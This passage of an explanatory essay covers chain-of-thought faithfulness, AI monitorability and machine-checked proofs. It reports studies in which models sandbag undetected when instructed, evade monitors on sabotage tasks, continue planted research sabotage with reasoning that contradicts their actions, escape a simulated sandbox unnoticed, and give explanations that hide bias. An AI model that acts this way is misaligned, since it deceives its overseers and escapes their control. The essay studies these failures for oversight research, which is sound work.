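Researchers can fit M and c by running the same texts through both versions of the model and comparing the activations, without labeling the texts again. For example, the old activation for a text about food might be (3, 4), which scores 4.8 on the food direction (0.8, 0.6). After more training, the same text might give (−4, 3), which scores −1.4. A map that turns every (x, y) into (y, −x) changes this back to (3, 4), so the probe works again.

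Dingeto cites a concurrent report of the same drift and repair in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The repair requires few resources, but developers have to know they need it and must keep the old model or its activations for comparison. It restores only the probe's ability to read the information, which the updated model may use differently.

Verbalizers can still work without adjustment after some changes to a model. Torrielli's team applied Anthropic's released verbalizers, unchanged, to twelve fine-tuned models, which are copies given extra training for a particular purpose. Each model had learned to hint at one secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The verbalizers named the secret word at 14 to 27% of tokens.

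A verbalizer might have guessed the word from the conversation, so the researchers looked at prompts that were identical for all three words and didn't contain any of them. On these prompts, the descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12 to 25% of tokens and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. This is strong evidence that the verbalizers were reading something new in the activations. But the fine-tuning was light, and the researchers didn't train new verbalizers for comparison, so it is unclear how much the old ones missed.

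### When the model is closed or withdrawn

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for several open models, so Torrielli's team and others could test the method. Most of the evidence about how often NLAs produce false claims comes from these outside tests. But the main case studies used Claude models whose activations only Anthropic can read.

Outsiders can therefore check whether NLAs work on open models, but not whether Claude Opus 4.6 planned its rhyme or why an early version answered in Russian. They can repeat some of the behavioural experiments by sending the same prompts to the public model. A failure to reproduce a result would be hard to interpret, though, because the public version may differ from the one studied, as may have happened with the preference for even numbers. Once a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can only reanalyse the transcripts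 and descriptions the company has published.

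## Reasoning that models do not write down

Outsiders who can't read a closed model's activations may still be able to read its written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text it produces while working towards an answer. Reading this text requires no translation tool, because it is in effect the model's own description of its work. But like an NLA's description, it can be incomplete or false.

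Models write out their reasoning partly because they have to. A language model with 50 layers can perform at most 50 steps in sequence before it must choose the next token. The model can then read that token and start again at the first layer, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to 50,000 steps. The text works like scratch paper, and on a hard problem a reader should be able to see much of the work. How much of it the reader sees depends on how much the model can do without writing.

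### Does the text affect the answer?

To test whether a model needs its written reasoning, researchers can cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer without the text, it probably didn't need the text for that question.

Researchers can also insert an error into a model's written reasoning. Suppose the model correctly writes that 12 tickets at £3 each cost £36, and the researchers change £36 to £46 before letting it continue. If the final total is £10 too high, the model was using the text. A correct total is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or noticed the mistake.

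To test whether the reasoning leaves something out, researchers plant a hint in the question, as Denamganaï did when testing NLAs. They take the cases where the hint changed the answer, then calculate:

disclosure rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all changed answers

The early results were discouraging. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' written reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and found that the models depended heavily on the reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others. On most tasks, larger models depended on it less. The same year, Turpin and colleagues biased questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. The biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned them. By 2025, models trained to reason at length did better but still left out most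 of the hints they used. In a study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, did so in 39%.

These tests become less informative as models improve. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that they rely on models falling for tricks or making reasoning mistakes, which better models do less often. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, suggests that no single measure is enough for every task.

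### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues tried a different approach. If an explanation truly describes how a model decides, it should help somebody predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested this in four steps:

1. Give a model a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and record its answer and explanation.
2. Find a similar case in the same dataset that differs in at most two details, such as age and type of chest pain.
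3. Ask a second model, the predictor, to guess the first model's answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. Ask the first model about the similar case and check both guesses.

The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations deliver. Denamganaï's gain for NLA descriptions uses the same calculation. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they deliver 10 of the possible 30 percentage points, so the score is about 33%.

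The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. They averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11 to 37%. The conclusion was the same when predictors read the model's written reasoning instead of the explanation meant for users.

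A good explanation might help only because it describes a sensible way to answer the question. To test this, the researchers compared each model's explanations with ones written by other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other models were more capable. This suggests that models can report something about their decisions that an outsider can't infer from the answer.

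Some explanations still badly misled the predictors. In about 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation was the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

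That example, which suggests a hidden preference, was not typical. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled predictors more often if the similar case differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. The models seem to have misled predictors more by explaining poorly how they used the most relevant facts than by hiding bias.

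This is good evidence that models' accounts of themselves contain real information. But the questions had only two possible answers, and most of the predictors' errors remained even with the best explanations. An account that helps predict a yes-or-no answer may still leave out most of how a model plans and carries out a long task.

### How much a monitor can catch

Companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

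*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, scores this by multiplying two rates:

score = share of bad cases the monitor flags × share of good cases it leaves alone

A monitor that flags 80% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

The score draws on several kinds of tests. Some change the input, much as a planted hint does, and check whether the monitor notices the effect on the reasoning. Others use problems with known solution methods and check whether the reasoning reveals which method the model used. According to the summary of *Monitoring Monitorability* on DAIR.AI's website, monitors may also have to predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task's tests. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring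 code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so other researchers can use them on models whose reasoning they can read.

In March 2026, OpenAI still considered models' written reasoning generally easy to monitor and found that models struggled to control it. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

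The comparison by length matters because Astra also tends to write less. If shorter reasoning explained the whole difference in their scores, the two models would score about the same when they wrote the same amount. They mostly did not, so Astra's text also seems to reveal less per word.

When OpenAI also instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. The company found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, because some harmful decisions also need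 little reasoning.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed a related problem earlier in the year. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, researchers gave it a partly finished task that already contained small acts of research sabotage. The final version of the model continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it continued, its actions were much more likely to be inconsistent with its written reasoning.

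### Harder problems without written steps

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might weaken. A follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The results, which AISI summarises in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), come from its tests of models before release.

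One test used maths problems that models had to answer without writing down any steps. The researchers estimated each problem's difficulty by how long a student who is good at maths competitions would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model in the test had got beyond about 6 minutes.

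This measures how much reasoning a model can leave unwritten, not how much it leaves unwritten when it is free to write. It also concerns maths, and models may be able to do less reasoning without writing it down on other kinds of work. But monitoring can no longer rely on a model having to write down its steps to solve a moderately hard problem. Tasks that take people days should still require a lot of writing, though the text may not include every decision that matters.

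The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The report has no data on how often models do this in ordinary use, without explicit instructions.

In another test from the same report, researchers had models try to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This version had its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it got out undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. The test shows that monitoring actions alone is becoming less dependable. Because the monitor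 never saw the model's reasoning, the test doesn't show whether reading it would have helped.

### Reasoning in activations

Looped transformers can take more steps without writing them down because they run the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Each pass after the first starts from the activations that the previous pass produced.

A looped transformer works in a similar way to a method for finding square roots. For the square root of 2, the method starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with (x + 2/x) ÷ 2. Starting from 1, the next guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. Each repeat of this short calculation brings the guess closer to the answer, and the computer only has to output the last one. A looped transformer improves a long list of numbers instead of a single number, and nobody wrote its rule by hand.

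新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese explainer, describes two earlier results. Google researchers found that a k-layer network looped L times can nearly match an ordinary network with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. In another study, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters performed like a model with 50 billion.

Later loops can also overwrite correct deductions and even undo a finished solution, a problem Liu (2026) calls "latent overthinking" in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. To prevent this, Liu adds a connection that learns which earlier results to keep and how much of each new update to apply. With it, a network with only 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving past 20,000 steps.

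Those steps produce no text, so anyone who wants to follow them has to study the activations. Rodrigues and Kang did this with another Sudoku network and found that the directions people could read mattered little to the solution.

Small research models differ greatly from commercial chatbots, about which less is known. Two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model used a looped design that could hide some or all of its reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers also saw the model reasoning less in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

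If that is right, any looping in Astra adds few steps compared with writing. Doubling the depth of a 50-layer model would give 100 steps per token, while writing 1,000 tokens gives up to 50,000 steps. Extra depth could still let a model solve some problems without writing out its reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figure.

### Is capability to blame, or training?

Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses whether the looped design explains Astra's short reasoning. The Chinese translation, 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, says it probably doesn't, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and needs to write out less reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than its sibling Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. This reasonably explains why Astra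 writes less, but not why it also scored lower in most comparisons at equal length.

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It uses two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing, and how well it can control what it writes. The first improves as the model gets better at predicting text during its initial training. Researchers measure this with perplexity:

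perplexity = 2 to the power of the average of −log₂(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives two such tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the average of −log₂ p is (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2, so its perplexity is 2² = 4.

Models with lower perplexity tended to be better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and some design changes were also associated with improvement. Models' control over their written reasoning had other causes. It could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls the measures of both abilities imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

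draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all leading laboratories to publish their own figures. Lowering perplexity is one of the main ways developers make models more capable, so part of the problem seems to come from capability itself. A developer could avoid that part only by giving up some of the improvement.

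Other causes are easier to control. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper that Pachocki co-wrote, warned that readable reasoning might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, attributes only part of Astra's decline to capability and suggests that other causes contributed.

Grading a model's reasoning during training is one suspected reason that models leave some of their reasoning unwritten. If a model is rewarded for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write what graders like instead of what it uses. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it expects that enough such training would cause one. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating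 the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the additional concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

Training may also be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that carries information about its own output:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty left after reading the reasoning

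If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, the uncertainty about its answer is 1 bit. Reasoning that makes the answer certain removes that uncertainty and so carries 1 bit of information, while empty phrases carry none. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model cannot learn to satisfy one.

The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, for instance by training it to be very short. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose reasoning they had not degraded, the extra training also made unsafe responses easier to predict. But reasoning can reveal what a model will answer without revealing why, and a model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps may still omit them. The method would need testing on a model like Astra, whose reasoning became less informative without anyone intending it.

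## Checking results without understanding how they were reached

People who can't follow a model's reasoning can sometimes check its answer directly. This works best when checking an answer takes much less effort than finding it.

Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Suppose a machine that nobody understands reports that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Someone without the machine could find the factors by dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn, which would take 23 divisions because 83 is the 23rd prime. Checking the machine's answer takes one multiplication. The difference in work grows quickly with the size of the numbers. If both factors have 300 digits, multiplying them by the method taught in schools takes 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. Trying one prime after another could take about 10²⁹⁷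 divisions. Faster methods exist, but no published method lets an ordinary computer factor such numbers in practice.

Multiplying the two numbers confirms the answer whether the machine calculated it, guessed it or copied it. But this confirms only that their product is 8,051. If the answer had also included the claim that both numbers are prime, somebody would have to check that separately. Many claims have no quick check. For example, a short calculation usually can't confirm that a chess move is the best one, because the opponent has so many possible replies.

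### How a computer checks a proof

A mathematician who checks an ordinary proof has to follow it, filling in the steps that its author skipped as obvious. A formal proof skips nothing. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that people leave the checking to a computer. The most popular program for this among mathematicians is Lean, and the process has three stages:

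1. Somebody writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language. They can use definitions from Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language, citing theorems from the library where they help.
3. Lean turns the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one.

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 gives an idea of how small the steps are. In the usual formal definition, every natural number is either 0 or the successor of another, so 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), and so on. Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). The proof is then:

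2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4

Each equals sign applies one rule or definition. A reader can check the line by comparing each step with the rules, without understanding why the author chose those steps. The same method works for a proof with millions of lines.

The kernel is software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike of them in 2026, when AI models became good at finding bugs in the kernel and other Lean checkers. Some people worried that an AI system asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen one do so without being told to. One defence is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.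 That proof relies on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics.

### What people still have to judge

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives this attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem:

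for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean will still accept it as a statement, but it would reject any attempted proof. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes the mistake.

An expert would spot that error quickly, but others could be hidden in definitions. In October 2026, an AI system at the company Axiom Math produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that determine what the formal statement means, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

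This evidence rules out only some mistakes in the definitions. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition left one of these groups off the list, the statement would be false and the proof would fail. But the proof could still succeed if a faulty definition made the list too broad, because the statement would then only be weaker than intended.

The code may also prove a different theorem from the one in the accompanying paper. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers at once, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything,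 but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

### The proofs of 2026

Writing a formal proof used to be slow. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took 20 years of human work. In 2026, AI systems began writing much longer proofs in days. They started with results mathematicians already understood, then moved on to ones nobody had proved.

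Fermat's Last Theorem was among the first kind, since people understood the argument long before a machine checked it. According to Anthropic, dozens of AI agents under one researcher formalised the proof in 11 days, following a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard describes compiling the 13.4 million lines of code on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and confirming that they check out. He had already been 99.9% sure that the proof was sound, and he found no new mathematics in the formal version.

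The classification of finite simple groups also had a human proof, about 15,000 pages long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by Axiom Math staff formalised it in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A proof that long is hard to read in full without missing something, so the check did more than confirm what people already knew. The main ideas still come from the human proof.

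Mathematicians had long asked whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents answered this in 88 hours, or about 100 years of agent time if all of them worked throughout. Their proof, announced on 8 September, shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations give infinite speeds. Scientific American reported at the time that the Lean certificate all but guaranteed that the proof was correct.

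On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who dispute the credit for the earlier work, released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a Navier–Stokes singularity that needs no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved a similar result for the related Euler equations. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked these proofs by how well people had "digested" them. He judged the Euler proof readable, but the Navier–Stokes paper readable only in a technical sense and in need of rewriting. Its strategy was still broadly clear to people: compute an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it.

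Mathematicians had expected that a proof might work this way, which made the strategy easier to recognise. Having human authors also helped. When Buckmaster and Alpöge released related results in September, Buckmaster explained the key ideas to Tao (2026) over the phone.

### VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis

The other two November results came with much less help for readers. One is about the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. For a table of numbers with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. The permanent has a plus sign instead, so it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, both involve about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. A shortcut that uses the minus signs computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no similar shortcut using only addition and multiplication. The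 conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP. VP is roughly the class of formulas that people can compute efficiently in this way, and VNP includes everything in VP as well as the permanent.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post, explains that an AI-written proof from Anthropic gives this minimum for a table with n rows, where c is some positive constant:

number of steps ≥ 2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

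An efficient method would need at most about nᵏ steps for some fixed k. That equals 2^(k × log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, so no efficient method can exist. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the permanent may be much harder than either proof shows.

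Both proofs came with a paper and a Lean version. Two days later, no human mathematician had checked Anthropic's argument, according to *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026), an unsigned Naru News explainer. People may be able to understand the ideas, since they at least have papers to start from.

Readers of OpenAI's October papers had the same kind of starting point, but it did not always help much. One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra for the basic properties of one construction, the model had to combine claims from throughout the paper.

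The Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme case. It concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, every zero except −2, −4, −6 and so on lies on the line of complex numbers with real part ½, which would mean that the primes never stray far from their expected frequency. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an accompanying paper.

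*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day. The Lean statement of the hypothesis takes only a few lines and was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers, Con-leche and nanoda, took just over 3 minutes on 64 parallel threads and about 28 minutes on 80, respectively (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

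Understanding the proof will take much longer. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge put the length of a written version at 60,000 pages. Alpöge also expects that most of the proof is unnecessary. After a very early look, Tao thought it used the full power of several modern areas of number theory. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

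Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. People could read Masullo's proof, but in late November they were still working through it and had not finished checking it. Alpöge's proof was already certain by then, even though nobody had read it. Mathematicians are still keen to read the longer proof. On 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

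Whether people need to understand a proof depends on why they wanted the result. Hundreds of theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and those are now settled whether or not anybody can follow the proof. By contrast, Tao (2026) argued a few days before OpenAI's announcement that a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would do little for weather forecasting or other direct uses of the equations. Its main value would be the further advances it leads to, and people can get those only from an argument they understand.

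### Where checking is slow or partial

Outside mathematics, a quick and nearly certain check is rare. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that nobody yet knew what the system did (*Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Anyone with access to the databases can confirm that a DNA sequence is there, but biologists have to run experiments to learn what the enzymes do and whether they are useful. No amount of computing is guaranteed to replace those experiments.

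Drugs take even longer to check. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine began a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that it found with AI. In Phase 3, researchers test a drug on many patients before applying for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. A successful trial would show that the drug helps patients on average, but not how the AI system found it or which of the system's other suggestions would work.

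With open-ended research, people may not agree on what counts as a correct answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The automatic scores therefore did not reflect a large difference that people noticed when they read the work. Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so using a model to grade the results would not have been a safe way to save time.

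| Field | What people need to know | Who or what checks it | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | Do the factors multiply to the number? | Anyone with a computer | One multiplication |
| Formal proof | Do the steps prove the intended statement? | Checking programs, plus experts who read the statement | Once the Riemann proof had compiled, about 3 minutes for one checker and 28 for another on a large computer, but much longer for Lean's own kernel |
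| Enzymes | What do they do? | Biologists in laboratories | Experiments. The function was still unknown weeks after the announcement |
| Drugs | Do they help patients safely? | Doctors, trial patients and regulators | Several years and a large trial |
| Open-ended research | Is the work sound and useful? | Experienced researchers | Expert time for every piece of work |

Checking the Riemann proof took little effort because experts had already spent years building and vetting Mathlib, so nobody had to define the zeta function from scratch and hope that the definition was right. The classification of finite simple groups lacked some of that preparation, so its statement is harder to trust.

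### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school-level maths problems (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). They had found that training a strong model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them.

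Their method trains a strong model, called the prover, against a much smaller one, called the verifier:

1. The prover writes solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role it tries to write correct ones, and in the "sneaky" role it tries to write wrong ones that look correct.
2. The verifier learns to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones.
3. Training rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that it finds convincing.
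4. The process repeats with the improved models.

Suppose the verifier gives a correct but compressed solution a 40% chance of being right, and a correct solution with every step spelled out a 90% chance. The helpful prover gets a higher reward for the second, even though both answers are right. The sneaky prover prevents the helpful prover from cheating by just sounding confident, because if the verifier rates confident language highly, the sneaky prover will soon give it wrong solutions that sound confident.

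As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though no people had taken part in the training, only the small verifier. But the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely for correct answers. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same process can teach a model to mislead them. The researchers knew the right answers to all the problems, but developers won't know the answers to the questions where they most need a checker.

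*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. One learns only to find correct answers, and the other learns to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker checker can follow. The rewritten solution may not reflect how the first model found the answer. It can still be used to check the answer, as long as each step holds, but as an explanation of how the first model works it has the same weakness as a plausible but unfaithful NLA description.

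Formal proof avoids the verifier's main weakness, because confident wording has no effect on Lean's kernel. But it doesn't make proofs easier to read. Training that rewards a model only for proofs that Lean accepts does not favor short or clear ones, and the Riemann proof is neither. To get proofs that people can learn from, developers would also need to reward clarity, using a measure that is hard to cheat.

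### A correct result and the system behind it

People who check one of a system's results learn little about whether the next is correct. OpenAI's October release included many proofs that Lean had checked. It also included three papers on the same kind of task that had no Lean code and have since been retracted because of a sign error.

A system's success in one field is an even weaker guide to its success in others. Williams suggests that models may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch's results support this possibility, since models from the companies behind the November proofs fell short on ordinary research tasks.

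A correct proof is also no evidence that the system that wrote it is safe. Buzzard first tried to compile Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem inside a sandbox, because AI-written code could in principle delete files. The people who checked the Riemann proof ran their checkers on an exported copy that contained only the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Neither Buzzard nor the Riemann checkers reported finding anything harmful, but a valid proof would not have ruled it out. Similarly, the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective could answer a maths question correctly, and checking that answer would not have revealed the objective.

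## What science accepts as known when no one follows the reasoning

Mathematicians accepted the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anybody had read it. Philosophers have disagreed about what kind of knowledge such a proof gives people since the 1970s, when mathematicians used a computer to prove the four colour theorem.

### A proof that nobody could survey

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any map on a flat surface, even if countries that share a border must have different colours. Francis Guthrie noticed this in 1852 while colouring a map of English counties, according to Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, in three steps:

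1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them.
2. Show that it must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a fixed list.
3. Show that it can't contain any of them, because a four-colouring of a certain smaller map would then yield a four-colouring of the whole.

The proof that no map needs five colours works by contradiction and relies on a list of arrangements of regions that only a computer could check in full. Anand, an independent researcher, counts 1,482 arrangements in the version published in 1977 and 633 in a later proof by another team. *Four Color Map Problem* (2000) recounts that many mathematicians suspected a counterexample might still turn up, and complained that they had seen only a program and the results of an "experiment".

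In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko turned this complaint into an argument. Mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can check all of it. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of the four-colour proof, but mathematicians accepted it because computers are usually reliable, and the evidence for that comes from physics and engineering. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem must also accept that some mathematical knowledge rests on experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius named Simon so much that "Simon says" counts as a step in their proofs. "The computer says" is the same kind of step, except that people have evidence for trusting computers.

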